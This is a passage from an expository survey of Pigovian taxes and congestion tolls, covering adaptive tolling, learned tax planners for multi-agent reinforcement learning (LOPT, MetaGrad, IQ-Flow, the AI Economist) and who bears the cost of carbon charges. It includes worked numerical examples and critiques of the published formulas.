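A toll can adjust quickly if drivers change their habits slowly. In *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks*, Como and Maggistro (2019) studied tolls that respond at once to the traffic on each road while drivers' route preferences change slowly. They proved that traffic settles at the social optimum under marginal-cost tolls of this kind. In their simulations, traffic reached the optimum faster than with fixed tolls, and the tolls still worked when the network or the amount of traffic changed. But when traffic information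 reached drivers after a long enough delay, the responsive tolls oscillated, while fixed tolls stayed stable.

### Moving the tax slowly towards the externality

Congestion is only one use of the smoothed update. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, apply it to a broad class of games in which agents keep changing their behaviour:

new tax on i = (1 − b)·old tax on i + b·eᵢ

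eᵢ = marginal cost to society of i's action − marginal cost to i

The second line is the externality at current behaviour. The tax is a rate per unit of the activity, so an agent that does twice as much is taxed twice as much.

The agents must adapt much faster than the tax. Maheshwari and colleagues let both step sizes shrink over time, with the tax's shrinking faster. For example, the agents' step size at update n could be n^(−0.6) and the tax's n^(−0.9). By update 10,000, the agents' step size is about 0.004, which is about 16 times the tax's, and the ratio keeps growing. The agents then have time to come close to equilibrium before the tax changes much. The designer doesn't need to know how the agents learn, as long as their method would reach equilibrium under a constant tax.

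When the agents and the tax have both stopped changing, the tax equals the externality. Adding it to an agent's own marginal cost gives

marginal cost to i + eᵢ = marginal cost to society

Each agent therefore weighs its next unit exactly as a planner minimising the total cost would. Maheshwari and colleagues proved that such a resting point exists, that there is only one, and that it is socially optimal. Their proof needs two main conditions:

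- For every possible tax, the agents have a single equilibrium, and it shifts smoothly as the tax changes.
- The social cost is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl and has a single lowest point.

Escape Room with three agents doesn't meet the theorem's first condition, because staying at the start is also an equilibrium even with a correct tax. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this game, which is one of the standard tests for taxing learning agents.

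Even if a resting point is optimal, the agents and the tax may never reach it. For road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues proved only that tolls converge if they start close enough to the right values and move in small enough steps. They also assumed that, at the optimum, every route tied for best carries some traffic. They proved convergence from any starting point for a class of games in which each agent's cost depends on its neighbours' actions, provided that agents affect one another equally in both directions and not too strongly.

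Many earlier methods adjust the tax by gradient descent instead. They estimate how a small change in the tax would alter the social cost and move the tax in whichever direction lowers it. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can fail with two identical roads, each of which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The best split is half and half, for an average of 0.5 hours. If the toll on road 1 exceeds the toll on road 2 by d, the average time in equilibrium is

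average time = (1 + d²)/2 if d is between −1 and 1, and 1 otherwise

Suppose road 1 has a toll of 1.5 and road 2 has none. Everyone drives on road 2, which takes an hour. Lowering the toll to 1.4 changes nothing, because road 2 is still cheaper for everyone. The gradient is zero, so the method stops at the worst possible outcome.

The externality still shows how to change each toll. Road 1 is empty, so an extra driver there would delay nobody and its toll should fall towards 0. An extra driver on road 2 would impose an externality of 1 on the others, so its toll should rise towards 1. With b at 0.1, the difference between the tolls falls from 1.5 to 1.25, then 1.025, then 0.82. At that point some drivers return to road 1, and both tolls eventually settle at 0.5.

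The externality is also easier to estimate than the gradient, which depends on how the agents' equilibrium would shift under a different tax. To estimate the externality, the designer needs only the marginal costs at current behaviour. For a road, the designer needs to know the amount of traffic and how much one more car would slow it down. If households' private costs depend only on their own electricity use, a grid operator needs only the marginal cost to the public.

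Traffic never settles completely, because drivers keep arriving and leaving in varying numbers. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, allowed for this on a set of parallel roads. They kept the toll's step size a fixed, so that it could go on responding. If on average a share μ of the traffic leaves at each step, the long-run average of the squared error in traffic and tolls is at most a constant times

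μ + a/μ

Halving a reduces the second term but not the first, which comes from the random arrivals and departures. If μ is 0.01, reducing a below 0.0001 brings little improvement. Chiu, Maheshwari and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Tolling in Arc-based Traffic Assignment Models*, proved a similar bound for drivers who choose their next road at each junction, assuming that delays increase linearly with traffic. They point out that tolls set by reinforcement learning, including a method that builds on Delta-tolling's comparison with free-flow times, usually need a lot of computation and aren't guaranteed to converge.

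### Estimating the payments before steering

A designer can also find out how an agent responds to money before trying to steer it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) does this with one agent and one principal, who makes the payments. The agent's actions affect both parties' rewards and the state they face later. Payments between them cancel out in the calculation of social welfare.

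The first phase estimates the smallest payment that would persuade the agent to take each action in each state:

smallest payment for action a = value to the agent of its best action − value to the agent of a

These values include the agent's later rewards. If a factory expects 10 over the rest of the episode from its fastest process and 7 from a cleaner one, the payment for the cleaner process is 3. The principal doesn't know these values, so it searches for the payment as BELGIC, the bargaining method described earlier, does, and holds each offer steady for many episodes. In BELGIC's setting, actions don't affect later rounds.

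In the second phase, the principal can get the agent to take any action by offering the estimated payment. The principal runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on its own reward minus that payment. If the payments are exact, the agent ends up with what it could have earned without them, and the principal gets the rest of their combined reward. The principal therefore maximises social welfare by maximising its own reward after payments.

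Like the BELGIC result, Helou's theorem limits the welfare regret, here over T episodes. Leaving out factors that grow only with the logarithm of T, the limit is of the order

T^α + T^γ + T^κ

Here α sets the length of the batches in the first phase, γ describes how fast the principal's losses grow while it learns in the second, and κ describes how fast the losses from the agent's mistakes grow. All three are below 1, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If α is 0.6 and the other two are 0.5, increasing the number of episodes from a thousand to a million cuts the average loss by a factor of about 16.

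The theorem requires the agent to learn well under any sequence of payments, which rules out an agent that refuses good offers to drive up the price. It also requires κ to be smaller than α, so that each batch is long enough for the agent's mistakes to average out. Finally, every state has to come up often enough for the principal to test offers there, which is hard to achieve in a large environment, where the search has to cover every combination of state and action. The search also happens only once, so if the agent's costs change afterwards, the payments will be wrong until the principal repeats it. A tax that keeps following the measured externality would adjust by itself.

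Helou's simulation is much simpler than the theory. An agent travels along a line towards a goal and can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that removes some of the pollution. The pollution builds up and harms only the principal. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Without payments, it nearly always moved fast. A constant subsidy for the detour led it to take more detours early in each episode, which reduced pollution and raised average welfare. Helou set the subsidy by hand to cover the agent's cost of reducing pollution, so the simulation did not test the two-phase method.

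## Training a planner to set the taxes

The methods so far calculate the tax from a measured harm, or search for the smallest payment that changes an agent's behavior. A designer can instead train a tax planner, a separate learning agent that sets the other agents' taxes and subsidies to raise social welfare. The planner tries different rates and learns from how well the group does, so the designer does not have to work out in advance which actions cause harm.

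LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax) is the planner most directly modelled on Pigou's idea. Hua, Jin and colleagues described an early version in *Learning Optimal “Pigovian Tax” in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Hua and colleagues presented the full method in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

### How LOPT works

At each step, the agents act on their own observations. The planner then sees the complete state and every agent's action, and chooses two numbers for each agent. The tax rate τᵢ is the share of its reward that agent i gives up. The taxes go into a bank, and the allowance rate δᵢ is the share of the bank that agent i receives:

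bank = τ₁·r₁ + τ₂·r₂ + … + τ_N·r_N

new reward of i = rᵢ − τᵢ·rᵢ + δᵢ·bank

Suppose one of two agents in Cleanup picks an apple worth 1 while the other clears waste. If the planner taxes the picker at 40% and gives all of the tax to the cleaner, the picker keeps 0.6 and the cleaner gets 0.4. The rates can change at every step, so the planner can tax an agent for picking apples and reward the same agent for cleaning a moment later.

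Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode.
2. The planner sets tax and allowance rates for every step of it.
3. Each agent updates its policy to increase its new reward, after taxes and allowances.
4. The planner updates its own policy to increase the sum of the agents' original rewards.

The planner and the agents learn by policy gradient methods. The planner's reward excludes taxes and allowances, so the planner can't raise its reward just by handing out money.

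It could still hand out far more than it collects. At each step, the payments to all agents minus the taxes on them come to

(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N − 1) × bank

which is zero if the allowance rates add up to 1. Hua and colleagues add these differences up over the episode, ignore whether the result is a surplus or a deficit, and penalise the planner in proportion to its size. The penalty encourages a balanced budget but doesn't guarantee one. (The printed training rule adds the penalty to the welfare term with the same sign, although the planner should make one small and the other large, so a working program has to reverse one of them.)

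Because taxes are percentages, the planner can't tax an agent at a step where it earns nothing. Hua and colleagues assume that an agent owes tax only at steps where its reward isn't zero. An agent that dumped waste in the water while earning nothing would harm everyone and owe no tax. The bank is also empty whenever nobody earns anything. Cleanup begins with no apples, so under this formula the planner can't pay the first cleaners until someone picks one.

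### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, LOPT quickly reached the highest possible total rewards, 9 with two agents and 8 with three. The agents learned to finish in a single step, with the right number at the lever and the rest at the door.

Plain policy gradient learners failed completely. Agents that could reward one another through an ordinary extra action did poorly, and their results varied widely between runs. LIO, in which agents learn to reward one another, and a decentralised variant of it came close to the best total, but both were less stable than LOPT because agents sometimes went back to acting selfishly.

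In two-agent Cleanup, LOPT came close to the best total reward on both the 7 by 7 and the 10 by 10 map. Nearly every method except LIO did well on the small map. The larger map has fewer apples and separated the methods better. Inequity aversion, which makes agents dislike unequal rewards, did much worse on it, and so did the learners that could reward one another directly. Methods that give agents extra rewards for influencing others or for curiosity held up better, but ordinary learners with no social mechanism did about as well.

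In five-agent Cleanup, LOPT did better than a standard learning method called PPO and the two methods that reward influence and curiosity. Hua and colleagues left LIO out of this comparison, so the result doesn't show how a central planner compares with agents that reward one another when the group is larger.

In one five-agent episode, two agents picked apples throughout, one cleaned throughout, and two began by cleaning and later split their time between cleaning and picking. The planner taxed the full-time pickers heavily and paid the full-time cleaner a large allowance. It paid the part-time cleaners allowances while they cleaned and taxed them while they picked.

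A planner that has to balance its budget needs to tax the pickers whether or not they do harm, because only they earn anything that can be used to pay the cleaner. Hua and colleagues describe the tax as a charge for the harm pickers do, and part of it may be, since an apple that one agent takes is no longer there for the others.

### Checking LOPT's theory

Hua and colleagues claim more for LOPT than high scores. They argue that by maximising social welfare, the planner learns to measure each agent's externality. Their definition compares the best possible total with the total when agent i takes its actual action and everyone else does what is best for the group:

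shortfallᵢ = best social welfare − social welfare with i's actual action

The paper then adds this shortfall to the agent's reward. As printed, the rule gives an agent a larger reward the more welfare it destroys. The argument only makes sense if the shortfall is subtracted, and the paper's own formula for taxing a firm subtracts the tax from profit.

Reversing the sign doesn't fully repair the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on taxed rewards, a lone defector gets 5 and two cooperators get 3 each. Defecting against a cooperator reduces the total from 6 to 5. Taxing the defector for that shortfall of 1 leaves it with 4, still more than the 3 it would get from cooperating.

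The rule fails because it counts the agent's own gain twice. The defector's extra 2 is already in its reward, and it also makes the shortfall smaller. If an agent gains g from an action that harms the others by h, the action changes the agent's reward by g − h under a Pigovian tax, but by 2g − h under the corrected LOPT rule. The LOPT rule therefore discourages the action only if the harm is more than twice the gain.

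The table shows an agent's reward when the other player cooperates, for three versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The third is the version with losses from the first section. The payoffs are listed in this order: lone defector, two cooperators, two defectors, lone cooperator.

| Payoffs | Cooperating | Defecting, LOPT rule as printed | Defecting, LOPT rule with sign reversed | Defecting, Pigovian tax |
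|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Hua and colleagues report that their rule makes cooperation the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. With the sign reversed, the agent still defects in the first game, does best by cooperating in the second, and is indifferent in the third.

One simple fix is to subtract only the other agents' losses, which gives the ordinary Pigovian tax. Another is to replace the agent's own reward with the negative shortfall instead of adding the two together. The result is a difference reward whose default action is the one that is best for the group.

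### What the theorems assume

Even a corrected formula for the tax requires knowing the best joint action, which nobody knows before training. Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the optimal tax must be approximated because it can't be obtained directly. They present two theorems meant to justify the approximation.

According to the first theorem, some pair of tax and allowance rates always produces the desired adjustment, provided we treat the other agents' actions as part of the environment. This is easy to see when an agent has a reward to tax. To take 3 from an agent that earned 5, the planner can tax it at 60% and give it no allowance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a planner will find those rates.

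According to the second theorem, when the planner maximises social welfare, its adjustments become "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax, as long as the agents' influence on one another is ignored. This is a strange condition for a theorem about externalities, because externalities consist of exactly that influence. "Qualitatively equivalent" is also a weaker claim than equality.

Two-agent Escape Room shows why high welfare isn't enough to identify the right tax. Social welfare is 9 for any transfer between 1 and 10 from the agent at the door to the agent at the lever. A planner that transfers 2 gets the same score as one that transfers 8, so nothing in its training leads it to set the transfer equal to the externality.

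The taxes that LOPT learned in that game don't match its own definition either. Once both agents do what is best for the group, each one's shortfall is zero, so neither should pay or receive anything. The planner nevertheless taxed the agent at the door and paid the one at the lever. An exact Pigovian scheme would differ from both. Its tax on going through the open door would be zero, because doing so doesn't lower the other agent's reward. Its subsidy for pulling the lever would be 11, because this raises the other agent's reward from −1, at a closed door, to 10.

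LOPT can still work because the faulty formula plays no part in training. The planner chooses the rates freely and is trained only to maximize the sum of the original rewards and balance the budget. It succeeds if its transfers make selfish agents cooperate, whether or not they match the harm each agent does. The experiments are therefore evidence that a planner can raise welfare in these games, but not that its taxes measure that harm.

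### Why an ordinary learner makes a poor planner

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that planners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in Escape Room. LOPT's planner also learns this way, which makes LOPT's success somewhat puzzling.

The cause is the delay that LIO was designed to handle. Agents respond to a payment only in later episodes, so no payment raises social welfare in the current one.

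Such a planner can only succeed by luck. A payment in one episode has to change the agents' behaviour, and the planner has to make the same payment again in a later episode, when the higher welfare will reinforce it. One of eight runs with this kind of planner succeeded, and it used the random seed the researchers had used to tune the settings.

LOPT's training rule, as printed, has the same weakness. LOPT may get better results because its payments don't reduce the planner's reward as long as the budget balances. In the 2022 experiments, every payment was subtracted from the planner's own reward immediately, while the benefit came much later, which would teach the planner to stop making payments. This is a guess, and other researchers would need to rerun the experiments to check it. Hua and colleagues had not released their code when the paper came out.

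### Planning for the agents' next lesson

Yang and colleagues' own method, MetaGrad, is the centralized version of LIO. Like a LIO agent, the planner calculates how its incentives in one episode will change what the agents do in the next, but it aims to raise social welfare instead of its own return.

Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad on larger versions of Escape Room. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the agents' rewards can total at most 28. The planner learned to pay each puller slightly more than 1, just enough to offset the penalty for pulling, which left a total of about 26 after subtracting payments. With ten agents and five pullers, the total reached about 40 out of a possible 45 before subtracting payments. The planner eventually paid nothing to agents at the door.

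These payments are far smaller than a Pigovian subsidy. In the five-agent game, if one of the two pullers stays away, the door stays shut and three agents get −1 each instead of 10. The external benefit of pulling is therefore 33. MetaGrad pays about 1 because its planner funds the payments and looks for the smallest one that works. The agents behave the same way under either payment, so the smaller one is better for whoever funds it.

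The smaller payment also leaves little room for error. If the penalty for pulling the lever rose slightly, a payment of just over 1 would no longer offset it, whereas a subsidy of 33 still would.

In two-agent Cleanup on the 7 by 7 map, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other picked apples, and their total reward came close to that of a single controller running both agents. With the ordinary planner, agents occasionally fired the cleaning beam but rushed for any apples that appeared, and the total stayed low.

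The planner needs each agent's policy parameters and learning steps to calculate how the agents will respond. Companies that own competing agents are unlikely to share this information. Yang and colleagues suggest training copies to imitate each agent's observed behaviour and using those in the calculation instead, as other researchers had already done in similar methods.

### Changing the game instead of the learners

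*IQ-Flow* introduced a planner in 2023 that doesn't need to know how the agents learn. The planner tries to change the rewards so that any agent pursuing its own interest also does what is best for the group.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player always gains 1 by defecting, so a payment of 1.5 for cooperating is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

In longer games, the planner has to estimate the value of actions over many steps. It keeps a record of states, actions and rewards from past episodes and uses it to estimate three things for each agent:

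- which action is best for the group
- which action is best for the agent under the original rewards
- which action is best for the agent once it includes the planner's payments

If the first and third differ, the planner adjusts its payments to bring them together. If the first and second are already the same, there is no dilemma, and the planner learns to pay little or nothing.

In five-agent Escape Room, IQ-Flow reached the maximum total reward of 28 faster than the IQ-Flow researchers' own version of MetaGrad. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached 45, but the researchers could not reproduce MetaGrad's success, and their version of it did about as badly as agents with no planner. The totals of 28 and 45 leave out the payments, unlike the 26 and 40 reported for MetaGrad.

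In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on a shared reward. MetaGrad came close, but it also rewarded the agent that was already picking apples, and this extra reward had no useful effect. IQ-Flow's results became unstable late in training, as the agents' behaviour drifted from what the planner had learned about. The researchers responded by restarting the agents' training from scratch every 1,000 episodes. A designer could do this in a simulation, but not with agents that other people own and use.

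They then froze the trained planner and used its payments to train a new pair of agents. The new agents learned much faster than agents with a shared reward and ended up with a higher total. This fits the earlier finding that agents learn slowly from a shared reward. A designer can therefore stop training the planner once it has found good payments, and examine what it pays for before using it. The planner would have to learn the payments again if the game changed.

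### Learned prices for a fishery

Escape Room and Cleanup are games built to test cooperation. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates a fish market with the risk of overfishing, a problem economists have studied for decades. Each fish caught today leaves fewer to breed, which reduces everyone's future catch, but the market price doesn't include this cost.

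In the simulation, harvesters learn how much to fish while a policymaker learns what prices to set. Neither initially knows how the fish stock grows. A government could implement the learned prices through a tax or subsidy equal to the difference between the learned price and the market price. If the market price of a fish were £5 and the policymaker set a price of £3 for sellers, the tax would be £2.

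In a setting where fish were scarce, the researchers compared the learned prices with market equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand. They measured how far the fish stock fell below its natural equilibrium at the worst point of each episode.

| | Market prices | Prices learned to protect the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the stock, on average | 97.3% | 63.3% |
| Stock left at that point | 2.7% | 36.7% |

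At the worst point, more than 13 times as many fish remained under the learned prices as under market prices. At market prices, the harvesters wiped out the fish in 9.79% of episodes, in one case after only 48 of 500 steps. When the policymaker set the prices, they did so in 2.24% of episodes and never before step 258.

The fish stock still fell by almost two thirds, and the policymaker sometimes failed entirely. Danassis and colleagues report that it did about as well as market prices on their other goals, including fairness and the welfare of buyers and sellers.

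They chose this approach partly because they consider it impractical to put a monetary value on the marginal harm. The policymaker instead maximises a mix of goals using weights the designer chooses. The resulting tax corrects an externality, but it equals the marginal external harm only if the weights happen to reflect what the fish are worth to future harvesters. Baumol and Oates similarly set a target instead of measuring pollution damage, although weights are harder to explain to voters than a limit on pollution.

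### The AI Economist

The best-known learned tax planner, the AI Economist, has a different aim. Stephan Zheng and colleagues published it in 2022, and Yang and colleagues used its simulated economy to test MetaGrad. In that economy, agents collect and trade materials and build houses for coins. Because their skills differ, some earn much more per house than others.

The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, as in the American federal income tax, and divides the revenue equally among the agents. It sees their incomes but not their skills, like the governments in Jacobs and de Mooij's model. It tries to maximise

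total coins × equality

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. An economy with 100 coins and an equality of 0.4 scores 40, while a more equal one with 80 coins and an equality of 0.6 scores 48. The planner prefers the second, although a simple sum of benefits would favour the first.

The planner's tax depends on how much an agent earns, not on what the agent does to others, so it is not a Pigovian tax. An agent that earns 50 coins by selling useful materials owes the same as one that earns 50 by grabbing them before a neighbour can. The planner's tax discourages some useful work as a side effect of increasing equality, whereas a Pigovian tax is meant to discourage the activity it falls on.

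Yang and colleagues found that MetaGrad's tax rates scored higher than the federal rates and those set by an ordinary reinforcement learning planner like the AI Economist's. MetaGrad taxed the lowest bracket much more heavily than the federal system and the next bracket less. Incomes were less equal than under the federal rates, but agents traded and built more, and even less skilled agents had more coins after tax. These results are averages over only four runs.

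The original AI Economist outperformed the federal rates. Yang and colleagues could not reproduce that result with their version, even when they followthe original method of first training agents without taxes and then phasing the taxes in. They suspect the extra settings this method requires are hard to tune. They also used a smaller map, so the two experiments aren't identical.

The ordinary planner did far better here than in Escape Room, though. Agents in this economy earn something under almost any tax, so the planner always gets some feedback. In Escape Room, a payment of 0.9 for pulling the lever has the same effect as no payment, because the agent changes its behaviour only for more than 1.

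In one run, MetaGrad initially set taxes too high. It started with agents that had already learned to work, and it quickly raised its score by taxing skilled agents so heavily that everyone ended up with nearly the same income. The score peaked after about 1,300 episodes, while the agents were still working as they had been trained to. Then they learned that work no longer paid, and production fell to its lowest point at around episode 8,900. The planner later cut its rates and production recovered.

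MetaGrad looks only one learning step ahead, so it missed a response that took thousands of episodes to develop. A Pigovian planner could have the same problem. For example, if it evaluated a carbon tax using only the first month's emissions, it would miss the reductions from people who later bought more efficient cars.

### Planners that compete with one another

A single planner can at least take the whole group into account. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, extended the AI Economist's approach to several governments, each of which sets taxes for its own households. The governments care about output and equality at home, and capital moves to wherever its tax is lower than average:

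capital gained = φ × (average capital tax − own capital tax) × own capital

Here φ measures how easily capital moves. Suppose two governments each have £100 billion of capital, φ is 0.5, and their capital taxes are 20% and 30%. The average tax is 25%, so £2.5 billion of capital moves from the second government to the first.

To keep training stable, Guo and colleagues let households act at every step while each government keeps its policy for several steps, just as an adjustable toll should change more slowly than traffic. They also start with a low φ and raise it gradually. With two governments, their method raised average output by 4.1% and reduced inequality of income and wealth by about 5%, compared with a standard method in which every agent learns independently.

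When either government cuts its tax, it draws capital away from the other, and its own objective doesn't count that loss. The planners therefore cause an externality themselves, and the simulation has no higher authority to tax them for it.

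## Deciding who pays and where the revenue goes

A tax can correct an externality without making the people who pay it any better off. On Pigou's two roads, the whole gain from the toll of 0.5 is the revenue, which averages 0.25 per driver. Nobody gains if the city wastes this money, but if the city returns it equally, each driver's cost falls from 1 to 0.75.

If the toll isn't refunded, drivers do even worse on quiet days. When half the usual number of drivers or fewer turn up, they should all take the shortcut, and they would do so without a toll. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) points out that a marginal-cost toll then doubles the cost of the trip without changing anyone's route.

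Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, studied larger networks where drivers never get the toll money back, and counted each driver's cost as travel time plus toll. If all drivers share a start and a destination, and the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, marginal-cost tolls never reduce the total cost.

The proof starts with a road that takes a·x + b hours when it carries traffic x. The marginal-cost toll is a·x, so a driver's time and toll add up to 2a·x + b. Without a toll, the driver would bear the same total if the road carried twice as much traffic. The tolls therefore burden drivers as much as a doubling of traffic would, and more traffic never reduces that burden in equilibrium. The result also holds for steeper curves if the power of x is the same on every road.

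Tolls other than marginal-cost tolls can help drivers even without a refund. In one version of Braess's paradox, every driver uses a new link and the trip takes 2 hours. A toll equivalent to 0.5 hours or more on the link makes them all avoid it, so trips take 1.5 hours and nobody pays the toll. Marginal-cost tolls lead to the same routes, but each driver pays the equivalent of 0.5 hours, which brings the total cost back to 2. Cole and colleagues proved that when travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, no tolls can reduce drivers' total cost, counting tolls, more than closing the right roads can.

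### Scoring agents on their untaxed rewards

In a simulation, the designer taxes an agent by subtracting a number from its reward. Nobody receives that amount unless the designer adds it to another agent's reward, and the tax itself uses up nothing of value. The designer should therefore train agents on their taxed rewards but measure social welfare by the sum of their untaxed rewards.

Measuring welfare by taxed rewards can hide an improvement. On the two roads, the toll cuts the drivers' total travel time by a quarter, but their total cost including tolls stays the same.

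Total taxed reward can also rise when the agents' behavior hasn't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, changing the default action from cooperating to defecting raises two cooperators' combined taxed reward from 6 to 12. LOPT's planner avoids this problem because its reward excludes taxes and allowances. The taxed and untaxed totals are equal only when the budget balances.

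Some penalties use up real resources. Cole and colleagues mention tolls that take the form of delay, which no one can refund. If a designer punishes an agent by making it wait, and the group collects fewer apples as a result, the calculation of social welfare should include that loss.

### Equal rebates or lower taxes

A government can return the revenue in equal payments to everyone or use it to cut other taxes, in the hope of a "double dividend". Economists distinguish two versions of that idea.

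In the strong version, replacing an income tax with a pollution tax improves the economy even if we ignore the environment. Jacobs and de Mooij point out that this can't happen if the existing taxes already served their other purposes as well as possible. Bovenberg and de Mooij's argument about work also counts against it.

The weak version of the double-dividend hypothesis is only the claim that cutting a distortionary tax is a better use of the revenue than equal payments. Suppose a pollution tax raises £100 million and the marginal cost of public funds is 1.3, meaning that each extra £1 raised through income tax costs taxpayers £1.30. Equal payments would be worth £100 million to the people who receive them, while using the money to cut income tax would be worth £130 million to taxpayers.

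Many economists accept the weak version, but Jacobs and de Mooij object that it ignores the equality lost by cutting the income tax. If the government had already set that tax well by its own values, this loss would exactly cancel the extra £30 million. The tax cut is the better choice only if the government had been redistributing too much.

*The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation* compares using carbon tax revenue for equal payments with using it to cut taxes on work, in four economic models covering regions at different levels of development. In most cases, the equal payments helped people on low incomes more than the tax cuts did.

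### Who bears a carbon charge

A tax is regressive if poorer people pay a larger share of their income. Suppose a household with an income of £20,000 pays £300 a year in carbon tax, and one with £100,000 pays £700. The tax takes 1.5% of the first income and 0.7% of the second, so it is regressive. If each household then gets back £500, the poorer one ends up £200 better off and the richer one £200 worse off.

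An OECD review found that carbon taxes tend to be regressive in developed countries and progressive in developing ones. They are regressive in the United States, but Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) found in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* that this barely justifies lowering the rate. With carbon valued at $200 a tonne, the Pigovian tax on household energy and petrol is about 40 cents per dollar spent. The best single rate was only 0.2 cents lower.

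Whether to lower a carbon tax to help poorer households depends on why they spend a larger share of their money on energy. If the only reason is that they have less money, a lower carbon tax helps them no more efficiently than a lower income tax would, and it adds pollution. A lower carbon tax makes sense if people with low earning ability would use more energy than others even at the same income.

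To separate the two explanations, Craig and colleagues asked 1,448 people how they would spend a small permanent rise in income. They compared the answers with the actual spending of 46,918 households at different incomes. The two patterns matched closely, which suggests that income explains most of the difference. The result relies on people predicting their own spending correctly. It also concerns only the tax rate, so poorer households may still need a rebate.

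Jacobs and Van Der Ploeg add, in *Should pollution taxes be targeted at income redistribution?*, that the tax should be higher if the poor suffer most of the damage from pollution.

Equal rebates can protect poorer households on average but not every one of them. Missbach and Steckel (2026) studied 88 countries in *The heterogeneous effects of climate policy on households* and found that income alone usually does not reliably predict how much a household will pay. In an earlier version, *Compensation Design for Carbon Pricing with Horizontal Heterogeneity*, costs generally differed more among households with similar incomes than between rich and poor households.

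Suppose two households have the same income, but one burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year and the other burns 200. A tax of 40p a litre costs them £400 and £80. If both get back the average of £240, the first still loses £160, unless cleaner air and a cooler climate are worth that much to it. The government can't make up the loss by paying households for each litre they burn, because the payment would cancel the tax.

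A government could base the rebate on characteristics that people can't easily change to get a larger one. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, tested this for an American petrol tax. Income, family structure and location together predicted only about a third of the variation in households' petrol spending. Even with rebates based on all of these, more than a third of households were worse off after counting the benefit of lower emissions. Predictions were no better for gas, electricity, alcohol or tobacco.

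A government that cares only about total welfare might accept these losses. But Sallee argues that even a few losers can block a policy.

Whether Canadian households gained from the federal fuel charge depended on which effects analysts counted. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) published *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* in 2024, about six months before the charge ended. The average household received more in rebates than it paid in the charge and the sales tax on it, as CTV News reported. After including wider economic effects such as lost jobs, the PBO found a net loss for the average household in most income groups.

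The PBO's reports from 2022 and 2023 mistakenly included the effects of the industrial carbon price. According to Global News, correcting the error left the main conclusions much the same. These figures don't include the benefit of slower climate change, so they can't show whether the charge was worthwhile overall.

### Why victims usually don't receive the tax

In *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities* (1972), William Baumol argued that when pollution affects many people, taxing the polluter is enough, and the victims should neither receive compensation nor pay a tax. This rules out compensating victims with the revenue, even though that may seem fair.

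Compensating people for harm weakens their reason to avoid it. In Coase's smoke example, residents could avoid $100 of damage a year by moving away for $40. If they receive $100 a year for staying, they have no financial reason to leave, and new residents may come because they would be compensated too.

The same applies to learning agents. If a designer fully compensates an agent for the reward it loses to others' actions, the agent has no reason to learn to avoid those losses.

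A payment that doesn't depend on what the victims do avoids the problem. For instance, the government could pay a fixed sum to everyone who lived near the factory before the scheme was announced, whether or not they later moved. Without such a payment, an efficient tax can still leave victims worse off than if the factory had never opened.

### One toll for drivers who value money differently

The calculation for the two roads assumed that all drivers value time and money alike. Suppose instead that each driver's cost is

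(1 − η)·travel time + η·toll

where η is the weight the driver gives to money, between 0 and 1. Half the drivers have a weight of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. Paying a toll of 1 is then as bad as 20 extra minutes of travel for the first group and three extra hours for the second.

With a toll of 0.5 on the shortcut, the first group takes the shortcut and the second takes the highway, which is the best split. The table shows each driver's cost, converted into minutes.

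| | No toll | Toll of 0.5, no refund | Toll of 0.5, equal refund of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money weight 0.25 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Money weight 0.75 | 60 | 60 | 15 |

The drivers who care most about time now gain even without a refund, but the others gain only if they get one. An equal refund makes both groups better off.

The city didn't need to know which driver belonged to which group. Any toll between about 0.17 and 1.5 would have produced the same split. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) proved that such tolls, charged equally to every driver, exist for any network where all drivers share a start and a destination. But finding them requires knowing how drivers' preferences are distributed, and some of the tolls may need to be extremely high.

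Without that knowledge, tolls can make traffic worse. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, considered tolls that a planner calculates separately for each road. If networks are complex enough and drivers varied enough, any such tolls that improve traffic on one network must make it worse on another. For parallel roads such as Pigou's, there are tolls that don't make traffic worse.

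### GTQ-learning

Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, gave each driver a personal toll instead. In their method, Generalised Toll-based Q-learning (GTQ-learning), drivers state their money weights at the start and then learn by trial and error which route costs them least. The toll for driver i is

toll for i = (marginal-cost toll + ηᵢ·travel time) / ηᵢ

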